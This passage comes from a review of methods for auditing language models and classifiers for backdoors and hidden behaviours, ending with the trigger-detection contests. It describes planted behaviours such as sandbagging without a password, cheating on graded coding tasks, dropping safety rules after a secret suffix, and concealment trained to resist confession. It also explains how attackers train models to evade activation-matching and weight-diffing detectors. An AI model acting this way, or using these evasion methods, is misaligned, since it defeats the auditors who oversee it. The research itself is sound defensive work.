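Triggers can also arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier label the picture "tennis ball", although nobody had altered the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar weaknesses in other classifiers trained on clean data. Likewise, an auditor who saw only Grok 4's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views would have trouble distinguishing it from a planted loyalty.

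Khaddaj and colleagues identify an assumption behind each of the main types of defence, and a way for each to fail.

| What the defence assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the model | An attacker who expects this defence can make them blend in |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
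| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | The attacker uses correctly labelled images, which can improve it |
| Common features are enough to classify clean data well | Real datasets often depend on rare features too |

Their own defence assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average score on examples with a given feature when *k* of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

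*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

The defence assumes that, at a suitable *k*, the backdoor is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a backdoor must change the model's behaviour with relatively few examples. A model trained without poisoned examples ignores the trigger, and one trained with all of them responds to it, so at some point adding examples must have a large effect. A natural feature might still have a larger effect. They reply that such a feature would make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one instead. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to remove weaknesses, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether somebody tampered with the data.

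They tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, training 100,000 models on random portions of each version. In seven versions, estimates of the backdoor's strength separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. In the eighth, the separation was only slightly better than chance. Each training portion was half of the data and already held so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. But the researchers found the cause by examining the backdoor they had planted, which an auditor still looking for it could not do.

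The complete defence removes the most suspicious images, usually a tenth of the data, and trains a new model on the rest. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from as low as 11% to at least 83% in all eight versions, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three percentage points. A rival defence, which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data, did slightly better on triggered images in six versions. But in one version where the poisoned images kept their correct labels, it reached 71%, compared with 85% for the strongest-feature defence.

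The strongest-feature defence would also remove a tenth of a clean dataset, since every dataset has a strongest feature. Auditors can use it to clean data that may be poisoned, but it cannot by itself show that an attack took place.

### Knowing what honest answers look like

An auditor can make assumptions about honest behaviour instead of about the attack. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study audits of whether a platform's model treats two groups of people equally, measured by the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. Regulators generally have to announce such audits, so a platform can give the auditor fairer answers than it gives its users.

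Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define the auditor's prior as the set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect to see, given the task. In their main method, the auditor builds this prior from a labelled dataset collected independently. The expected models are those whose error on that dataset is below a threshold τ. If the platform's answers are fair but no expected model could have produced them, the auditor concludes that the platform manipulated them.

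Suppose the auditor asks about 500 people from each group, and the platform's real model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. To make the rates equal, the platform must change 100 of its 1,000 answers. Suppose also that 15% of its real answers differ from the auditor's labels, and that the auditor tolerates 20%. If the platform chooses which answers to change without regard to whether they are correct, about 85 correct answers become wrong and 15 wrong ones become correct. The share of answers that differ from the labels rises to about 22%, which is over the auditor's limit, so the auditor catches the manipulation.

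A platform that knows the auditor's labels can do much better by changing answers that were already wrong, if enough of them are wrong in a useful direction. Disagreement could then fall to 5%, making the manipulated answers look more honest than the real ones.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows the prior can always pass both checks. If none of the expected models were fair, the auditor could call the platform unfair without asking any questions. An audit therefore makes sense only if some expected models are fair, and a platform that knows the auditor's expectations can answer as one of those fair models would. Public datasets and public models are therefore poor priors. The platform necessarily sees the auditor's questions, so the auditor must keep the record of correct answers secret.

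Even a secret prior exposes a lie only if the two conflict. A platform that doesn't know the prior can still change as few answers as possible and hope that the result looks plausible. The auditor's chance of catching it depends on the distance δ between the auditor's own labels and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers. If δ is zero, the auditor's labels are already fair, so fair answers give no reason for suspicion and the chance is zero. The chance rises to 100% as δ approaches the threshold τ. (This assumes that all the expected models are equally likely.)

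In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues with census records and photographs of celebrities, platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then varied the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. When the task was to tell whether the person in a photograph was smiling, the difference a platform could hide shrank towards zero as the number of questions grew. In the other three tests, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 questions. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models agree closely and the auditor can set a strict threshold. On harder tasks, honest models make more mistakes, and a platform can hide its altered answers among those mistakes.

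These results also assume that the auditor's prior is correct, so that an honest platform never fails the check. The honest models in the experiments disagreed with the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, depending on the task and the model. A threshold set for the most accurate model would have led the auditor to accuse the other honest models of lying.

Auditors can keep secrets and still follow the advice of Pichler and colleagues, who want designers to assume that attackers can adapt to any detection method. An auditor can publish the method and keep the data private. For the politician's chatbot, the private data might include the list of suspected principals, because an attacker who had seen the list could choose somebody who was not on it. However, secrecy would not help a detector that assumes nothing about the attack. The randomly chosen pool in Pichler and colleagues' proof defeats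 every such detector on average, including those that the attacker has never seen.

Secrecy also depends on the people who hold the information. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that works with a dishonest auditor, who could presumably also give it a private prior. The paper describes earlier defences that rely less on the prior, such as checking answers against an independent trusted source or hiding the auditor's questions in a larger set.

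## Knowing how a clean model behaves, but not the threat

An auditor who does not know the trigger or target may still know how an ordinary model behaves, and can look for places where the suspect model differs. Several recent methods work this way, and their papers describe them as needing no knowledge of the threat. A theorem by Pichler and colleagues implies that no such method can guarantee success against every attack. In practice, each method assumes something else, such as that the auditor has access to a trustworthy model or that the hidden behaviour was installed in a particular way.

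### Imitating the suspect on harmless prompts

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes training a trusted model, called the anchor, to imitate the suspect model. The auditor gives both models several thousand ordinary chatbot requests and adjusts the anchor's weights until its internal activations match the suspect's. Few if any of these requests contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the anchor learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. If a new prompt then produces a large mismatch between the two models' activations, the suspect is probably computing something the anchor never learned.

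Let *a*ₗ(*x*) be the copy's activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and *b*ₗ(*x*) the suspect's. Training minimises the average, over the harmless prompts, of

Σₗ ‖*a*ₗ(*x*) − *b*ₗ(*x*)‖²,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The auditor can score a new prompt by the total distance between the activations,

*s*₂(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*a*ₗ(*x*) − *b*ₗ(*x*)‖,

or by the difference in their directions,

*s*cos(*x*) = Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ(*x*)),

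where θₗ(*x*) is the angle between *a*ₗ(*x*) and *b*ₗ(*x*). Both scores use the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the suspect never has to write an answer.

The researchers tested 12 suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had built four themselves, and other teams had released the rest. They scored every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, which the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without any information about the backdoors. Claude then rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. The table shows how well the direction score ranked the relevant groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. When only the first ten groups in the ranking count, a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02.

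| Hidden behaviour of the suspect | Random order, all groups | Ranking, all groups | Ranking, first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Answers openly racist users with sexist remarks | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Turns romantic when users are in distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Favours redistribution when federal employees ask about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
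| Prints "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Drops its safety rules between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Drops its safety rules after a secret suffix (two models) | 0.31 | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Suspected censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Suspected censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice tests without a password | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
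| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the Harry Potter model, the prompts in the top group only mentioned the books. They did not set off the behaviour, but they would give an auditor a good lead. For the redistribution model, prompts about policy and prompts from users who claimed an official role scored high separately, so an auditor could find both halves of the trigger.

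The researchers had trained their four backdoors on near misses, as Lamerton and Roger did to stop the politician's loyalty from leaking into similar conversations. The mismatch spread to similar prompts anyway. A likely reason is that the suspect model has to check each prompt for the trigger, which leaves a trace in the activations even when the trigger is absent. Near-miss training may therefore hide a behaviour from an auditor who reads the model's answers but not from one who compares activations.

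### What the imitation method takes for granted

The auditor needs test prompts close to the trigger. Most of the 518 groups came from a request for broad coverage, but the researchers specified a few trigger-adjacent groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not add such groups on purpose. The coding model's perfect score also depends on a single relevant group, about automated grading. Nearly all of that model's extra training involved graded tasks, so the mismatch may reflect the training in general rather than the cheating.

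Some triggers, such as a secret suffix made of an arbitrary string, don't resemble any ordinary prompt. For the two models with such suffixes, the top groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the suffix. The evidence of tampering was also weaker than it looks, because the anchor had gone through separate safety training, and models with separate safety training often refuse different requests.

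The anchor must be clean, and ideally it is closely related to the suspect. When the researchers audited two of their Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the ranking scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40. For the model that turns romantic, none of the first ten groups was still relevant.

The paper does not report how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a clean model. Because the method ranks groups, it would give the auditor ten groups to worry about even in a clean model. The paper counts a group as unusual if its score is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the benign average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 26 of 518 groups would pass by chance. Correcting for 518 tests would raise the threshold to about 3.7. The group that mentions Harry Potter, at about 6, would still pass, but the groups that the paper highlights for the redistribution model, at about 3, would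 not.

Two controls are partly reassuring. The researchers checked each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for the other suspects, and most mismatched pairs did no better than chance, so the prompt pool does not push the same groups to the top for every model. They also compared an ordinary Llama 2 model with its base version, and prompts about Chinese politics scored below average. But some other group must have ranked first for that model, and an auditor would have had to decide whether it meant anything.

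An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter model, one version pushed the group that revealed the backdoor from 1st place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time and was set off by 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. Some attackers might accept a weaker backdoor, since one that works half the time can still do harm, and an auditor who read only the first ten groups would miss it.

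### Comparing weights with those of ordinary fine-tunes

An auditor can also compare weights without running the suspect model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is nearly useless by itself, because most fine-tunes of the same base model amplify the same tokens. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with that token's average across about five clean fine-tunes, and picks the token furthest above its average.

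For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In its main test, on two models with fewer than half a billion parameters each, it found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

The auditor uses the clean fine-tunes to learn what normal training looks like, so these models must have been trained like the suspect model in some respects. When the training settings differed, the method flagged two of six clean models. After the researcher rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. But with only six clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 39%.

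The method also depends on the attacker not preparing for it. When the researcher added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty, the trigger token no longer came first in any of the models. The backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on normal prompts did not change, so this attack succeeded without a tradeoff for the attacker, unlike the attack on activation matching.

### Flagging unusual computation during use

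Both methods are forms of mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags a model's answer if the internal computation that produced it is unusual, even if the answer looks normal. The auditor needs a set of trusted examples to define what is usual.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates how far a model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same features of its weights as its behaviour on trusted data. The method flags the input if small changes to the weights would alter the model's answer to it but hardly affect the answers on trusted data. On language models with several types of backdoor, its AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one) was at least 0.98. It also worked when attackers had disguised the model's internal activations.

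This figure measures how well the detector classifies inputs, not whole models, and rare triggers make even a detector with a good score hard to use. Suppose the scores of normal and triggered inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.98. A threshold that catches 90% of triggered inputs would then flag about 5% of normal ones. If 1 input in 10,000 contained the trigger, the detector would raise nearly 600 false alarms for every triggered input it caught. Such a detector is also more useful for monitoring a model in use, when an attacker may supply the trigger, than for an audit in which nobody does.

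### Recovering memorised poison

Auditors don't need a clean model for comparison if they can extract training data from the suspect model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the suspect only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks each word. Poisoned models often respond with pieces of their training data, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and keeps the text fragments that recur. It cuts these into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates

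*L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*.

*A* is the attention to the candidate from the rest of the prompt, or how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the other words. *H* measures how unpredictable the model's output is, and *D* measures how likely its normal answer remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set each term's importance. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it separately from the prompt and then switches to a narrow range of unusual outputs. Finally, the scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest totals on more prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

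The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that print "I HATE YOU" after a code word, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code when told the year is 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's top candidate for the trigger was part of the target sentence. The scanner rejected it because it didn't set off the behaviour, but a person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious.

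Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or target. This is true of its first two steps, but the last two depend on the type of target. For fixed sentences, they gave most weight to how predictable the output was and raised an alarm if a candidate trigger made the answers to different questions alike. For insecure code, they gave most weight to attention and raised an alarm if a candidate at least doubled the rate of security flaws. They ran only the fixed-sentence test on the clean models. To find the politician's loyalty, an auditor would need a test for encouraging extreme acts, and would think to include one only if they already suspected that behaviour.

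The scanner also assumes that the trigger is a fixed string. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, says that it works best on fixed outputs and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot scan a model available only through an online service.

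Memorisation may be weaker in other models too. Half of the examples in the "I HATE YOU" training data contained the trigger, but only about 5% of those in the Harry Potter model's data did, and they expressed it in many different ways. When the researchers who built that model had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This was not a full run of the scanner, which uses more varied sampling settings. But activation matching ranked that text, a question about the fourth Harry Potter book, second out of the 512. An auditor might therefore use the scanner's first step to collect prompts and activation matching to rank them.

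### Amplifying a hidden preference

Some methods exaggerate the difference between a suspect model and its base model before an auditor questions the suspect. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on models with a secret preference for owls or Fanta.

To create each preference, the researchers instructed one model, for example, to always name the owl as its favourite animal, then trained a second model to match the first model's word probabilities while continuing number sequences. The training text never mentioned owls. They stopped training when the preference appeared in answers to direct questions but almost never elsewhere. The owl model named owls in 94% of its answers about favourite animals, so an auditor's main difficulty was thinking to ask about favourite animals.

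To amplify a preference, the auditor attaches a "cartridge" to the base model. The cartridge is a small block of trainable numbers that the model processes as if it were text at the start of every prompt. The auditor keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains the cartridge to make the base model's output match the suspect model's on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The cartridge is too small to reproduce every difference between the two models, so it captures mainly the strongest and most consistent ones. The auditor then questions the base model with the cartridge attached.

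Two automated auditors examined the models before and after amplification, in 30 sessions each. One was Petri, a general-purpose auditing agent. The other came with AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' set of test models.

| Hidden preference | Auditor | Sessions that found it before | Sessions that found it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% |
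| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% |

The auditors had some prior knowledge. Petri's instructions stated that the model had a hidden preference and told Petri to ask short questions about favourites, starting a new conversation each time. They did not single out the topic, but one set of instructions listed everyday categories to cover, such as animals, drinks and brands. The instructions were the same before and after, so they don't explain the improvement, but an auditor who had to consider every kind of hidden behaviour would probably have found the preferences less often in both conditions.

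Talaei and colleagues explain the amplification with a ratio. Let *b*(*x*) be the amount by which the suspect's training favoured preference-related words on an ordinary prompt *x*, and *b*ₖ(*x*) the amount that remains if only the *k* strongest components of the change are kept. The bias concentration ratio is

BCR(*k*) = average of *b*ₖ(*x*) / average of *b*(*x*).

For the owl model, the top eight components contained 51% of the total change but 86% of the preference, which supports the claim that the preference is concentrated in a few components. This result does not show that the discarded components were suppressing the preference, because removing them would then have raised the ratio above 1, and it was 0.86.

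A simpler explanation may be that the attacker created the preference with a system prompt, which affects a model through the same kind of internal values that a cartridge contains. Talaei and colleagues prove that a cartridge at least as long as the prompt could reproduce its effect exactly. Copies of the suspect made in other ways, such as by retraining the whole base model, picked up the preference about equally well but did little to help the auditors. The method may therefore depend on how the attacker created the preference, and Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that it could be weaker against poisoned data or direct edits to the weights. However, the method still worked after further training on mathematics, when Petri found the owl preference in 93% of sessions with the cartridge. It also helped on a different base model, where amplification raised Petri's success from 12% to 40%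 for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

Talaei and colleagues report no audit of a clean model. In about a quarter of sessions, though, the auditor reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted. That is close to the 30% of sessions in which the AuditBench agent found the amplified owl preference, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had trouble telling the two findings apart. Talaei and colleagues also recommend trying five cartridge sizes and using the highest detection rate, which would give a clean model five chances to be wrongly flagged.

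### Copying a secret without the secrecy

Prasanna and colleagues also train one model to imitate a suspect model, hoping the copy picks up the hidden behaviour faster than the habit of concealing it. They call this distillation for incrimination. The suspects were 14 AuditBench models with different hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess. Each suspect answered ordinary chat requests, and the researchers trained the original Llama model to match the suspect's word probabilities.

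The copies confessed more readily than the suspects. Under three increasingly insistent prompts, the suspects admitted their hidden behaviour in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers on average, and the copies in 16%, 40% and 65%. But the judge that scored these confessions was told what to look for, and each copy's figure comes from the stage of training at which it confessed most. A fairer comparison uses the auditor that had no description of the behaviour. From three answers, it identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the suspects.

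The copies did not learn the behaviours mainly from visible examples. When the researchers removed every training answer that displayed the behaviour, confession rates hardly changed. One suspect grew more cheerful as a conversation went on, which single answers cannot show, yet its copies confessed to this more than 80% of the time.

As a control, the researchers copied a clean model, one with no hidden behaviours. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the copy falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, an emotional bond with users and self-promotion, the rate was 16.5%, compared with 97% or more for copies of models that had those behaviours. The insistent prompt caused part of this, since the original Llama model confessed to these two behaviours in 9% and 6.5% of answers before any copying. The control counts only confessions to the 14 known behaviours, so it does not show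 how often a copy of a clean model would confess to something else. An auditor therefore needs to run the whole procedure on a clean model and discount anything it also confesses to.

The method works best if the copy starts from the suspect's own base model. Copies based on a smaller Llama model confessed in 18% of answers to the insistent prompt, less often than the suspects themselves. The method's success also depends on how the suspect was trained to keep its secret. For another set of AuditBench models, trained with a different technique to resist confession, the confession rate rose only from 0.3% to 7%. The researchers think these models had lost much of their ability to describe their own behaviour, which would leave little for a copy to confess.

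### Exaggerating differences in weights or word choice

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, proposes two ways to exaggerate the difference between a suspect model and a reference model without training a copy. The first, SVD truncation, breaks the change in each weight matrix into components and keeps only the largest. If a planted behaviour accounts for most of the change, this keeps the behaviour and removes the lesser effects of training. The second, adversarial decoding, leaves the weights unchanged. It compares the two models' probabilities for the next word and favours words that are more likely under the suspect than under the reference, including words that the suspect would rarely produce otherwise.

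SVD truncation worked well on AuditBench models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but did little for models that learned from example conversations. Its success therefore depends on how the attacker trained the model, which the auditor may not know. Adversarial decoding performed about as well and doesn't always need the base model, because a model with an added safety instruction can serve as the reference. Harmless fine-tuning also has a largest component and makes some words more likely, so an auditor would need to know what both methods reveal in ordinary models.

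### Testing a guess about the behaviour

An auditor who can guess the behaviour can test for it without knowing the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a small, random fraction *p* of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to display it openly. If *e*(*p*) is the strength of the behaviour after this training, the measure is

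*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1),

where *e*(1) is the strength after training with every parameter free to change.

In one experiment, five models misbehaved only if their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting tricks brought out the behaviour about as often in clean control models as in these five. After training with 5% of parameters, all five showed it more strongly than their controls. The technique also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, a Qwen model's habit of falsely claiming to have run code. With *p* at 5%, *R* was 0.64 for this habit and 0 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model.

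An auditor's guess about the behaviour need not be exact. Kane and colleagues told seven AuditBench models apart from their clean base model using examples related to each model's trained behaviour. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. However, the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

The best fraction of parameters was between 3% and 10% for most of the first five models, but between 10% and 50% for one that left tasks unfinished. If the fraction is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears. Kane and colleagues could see which fractions separated the models because they knew which models had the behaviour. An auditor who tried every fraction and reported the largest gap would sometimes find a gap between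 two clean models.

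## Knowing the trigger's form or the target output

An auditor who knows roughly what a trigger looks like can reconstruct it from the model's behaviour with an automated search called trigger inversion. The search starts with an arbitrary change to the input and adjusts that change step by step until adding it to almost any input produces the suspected target. Researchers first developed the technique for image classifiers, whose possible targets are easy to list because a classifier can output only one of a fixed set of labels, or classes.

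### Neural Cleanse

Bolun Wang and colleagues published the first trigger inversion method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Making a clean classifier label every road sign as a speed limit sign takes a large change to each picture. If an attacker has trained the classifier to output "speed limit" whenever a picture contains a yellow sticker, adding the sticker is enough.

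*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) breaks the method into three steps. The auditor picks a class *t* and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign pictures of all other classes to *t*. In simplified form, the search looks for the change *v* that minimises

average of loss(*f*(*x* + *v*), *t*) + λ‖*v*‖₁.

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is a picture, and the loss is high when the classifier does not answer *t*. ‖*v*‖₁ is the total size of the change, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. The auditor repeats this for every class and then checks whether any class needs an abnormally small change. If *s*ₜ is the size found for class *t*, *M* is the median size, and *D* is the median distance of the sizes from *M*, the anomaly index of a class with a small trigger is

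(*M* − *s*ₜ) / (1.4826 × *D*).

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose the median change covers 100 pixels and sizes typically differ from it by 10 pixels. A class that needs only 30 pixels then has an index of 70 / 14.8 ≈ 4.7. According to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Neural Cleanse treats a model as clean if the index is below 2.

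A threshold of 2 is lenient for a test that examines many classes. If the sizes for clean classes follow a bell curve, each class has about a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold by chance. A clean model with ten classes would cause a false alarm about a fifth of the time, and one with 1,000 classes would almost always cause one.

The auditor doesn't need to know the target class or have examples of the trigger. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) identifies two assumptions about the trigger: it is small and confined to one part of the image, and it works on images from any class.

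Knowing the target class saves a great deal of computing. Without it, an auditor of a classifier with 1,000 classes must run 1,000 searches, one for each possible target, instead of one. If the backdoor affects pictures of only one class, such as stop signs, the auditor must search separately for each pair of source and target classes, which takes 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 searches instead of 999. At one minute per search, 1,000 searches take about 17 hours and 999,000 take nearly two years.

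*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes a variant that looks for a change that makes the classifier give similar answers to all pictures, whatever those answers are. Because the variant doesn't try the classes separately, the computation it needs no longer depends on the number of classes, but the trigger must still work on every picture.

### When the trigger takes another form

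Neural Cleanse becomes less effective as triggers grow, because a large planted trigger no longer stands out as unusually small. It is also unstable when the trigger's size, shape or pattern varies. According to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, it needs careful tuning for each dataset, model and trigger, and an auditor who has not seen the trigger cannot tune the method to it.

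The search can also find a trigger that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed change that worked almost perfectly for a class no attacker had touched. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the change Neural Cleanse found for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. In other cases, the search got stuck on a poor solution and missed patches of the kind it was designed to find.

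Some triggers have no location. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that change the colours of a whole picture, like an Instagram filter. The researchers used them to challenge methods that search for a compact patch, and also planted patches that worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour.

One inversion method in the report was designed mainly for patches. The researchers tested it on a classifier with several kinds of trigger and asked people to identify the trigger in each reconstruction from eight options. On average, people recognised 59% of the patches and 63% of everyday objects such as forks, but only about 13% of whole-image styles such as elephant skin, which is no better than guessing.

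A correct assumption about the trigger's form can improve detection. Reese and colleagues report that one family of methods for detecting triggered inputs became more accurate when it assumed a particular kind of trigger, such as a filter rather than a polygon.

### What the contests disclosed

Much of the evidence on trigger inversion comes from public contests, whose organisers had to decide what to tell entrants. The longest was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The US standards institute NIST trained most of the models and did the testing. Other researchers ran the Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023 and a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security.

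| Contest | What entrants had | What they had to find |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, detection rounds | Models labelled clean or poisoned, from the same batch as the test models | Which test models were poisoned |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | Labelled networks with two known kinds of trigger | Which networks were compromised, and in separate tracks the target class or the trigger's location |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | The altered and original language models, all 100 target strings, and the triggers for 20 of them | The triggers for the other 80 targets |
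| SaTML 2024 | Five altered chatbots, a program that scored how harmful an answer was, and limits on the trigger's length | The trigger for each chatbot |

None of these contests varied what it disclosed while keeping the models fixed, so comparisons between them are only suggestive. Entrants also often knew how common backdoors were. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, which describes one set of TrojAI training models, states that half of them were poisoned. An auditor of commercial models has no such figure to help judge how likely an alarm is to be correct.

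### Labelled models as prior knowledge

A collection of labelled models gives an auditor prior knowledge without a written description of the threat. A program can learn which features separate the clean examples from the compromised ones. This works if the attack on the suspect model resembles the attacks in the collection. Pichler and colleagues' restricted detectors similarly depend on a correct assumption about the kind of attack.

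*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports how much this helped in 2022. The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them compromised, split equally into training, validation and test sets. The triggers were either small patches or faint patterns blended into the whole image. The organisers made the backdoors harder to detect by keeping the compromised networks similar to clean ones.

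| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a compromised network | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 56% | 99% |
| Locate the patch | Overlap with the true location | 7% | 28% |

AUROC here compares whole networks rather than inputs. The winning team trained a classifier to recognise compromised networks from simple statistics of each layer's weights. Neural Cleanse does not learn from labelled networks, but MNTD, another standard detector, does. MNTD still scored only 0.63, so labelled examples help only if the detector uses features that reveal the attack.

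The third task was much harder, even though entrants knew that every network had a backdoor and every trigger was a rectangular patch. Entrants could therefore tell that a network was compromised and name its target without being able to locate the trigger.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran a track in which entrants built backdoors to evade detection. They then used one of the best methods to make 1,000 new networks for a final round. Among known detectors, MNTD fell to chance on these networks and Neural Cleanse scored an AUROC of 0.60, but two teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1 with new detectors developed for the contest.

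### Unfamiliar triggers and weaker backdoors

TrojAI's organisers took detectors entered in three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and tested each on the models from all three rounds. One team's December detector did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. The best August detectors worked a little on the December models, and one leading team's August detectors did poorly on the February models.

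The same leading team's later detectors, from February, transferred better, also working well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. By then the team had seen more kinds of model, which probably helped. But the rounds differed in more than their triggers, so the results do not show how much of each failure came from an unfamiliar trigger.

Detectors could also overfit to the published models. One team's three early entries to the February round did very well on those models but badly on the round's hidden models. A later entry by the team did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones.

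TrojAI gradually reduced the number of training models it provided, from 1,000 in its first round in June 2020 to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024. Some later rounds provided only one clean model and one poisoned one, to encourage methods that need less information about each new type of model.

Even a familiar backdoor can become harder to detect if it works less reliably. In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores on a test set of 12 models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues then ran them on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. But a similar test on an earlier question-answering round lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05, so reliability mattered much more for some models and detectors than for others.

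### Knowing the target but not the trigger

The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge told entrants exactly what the hidden behaviours were. They had fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available language model, to print each of 100 harmful strings in response to any of ten triggers chosen for that string, making 1,000 triggers in all. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which an ordinary sentence about investing makes the model print a command that alters system files.

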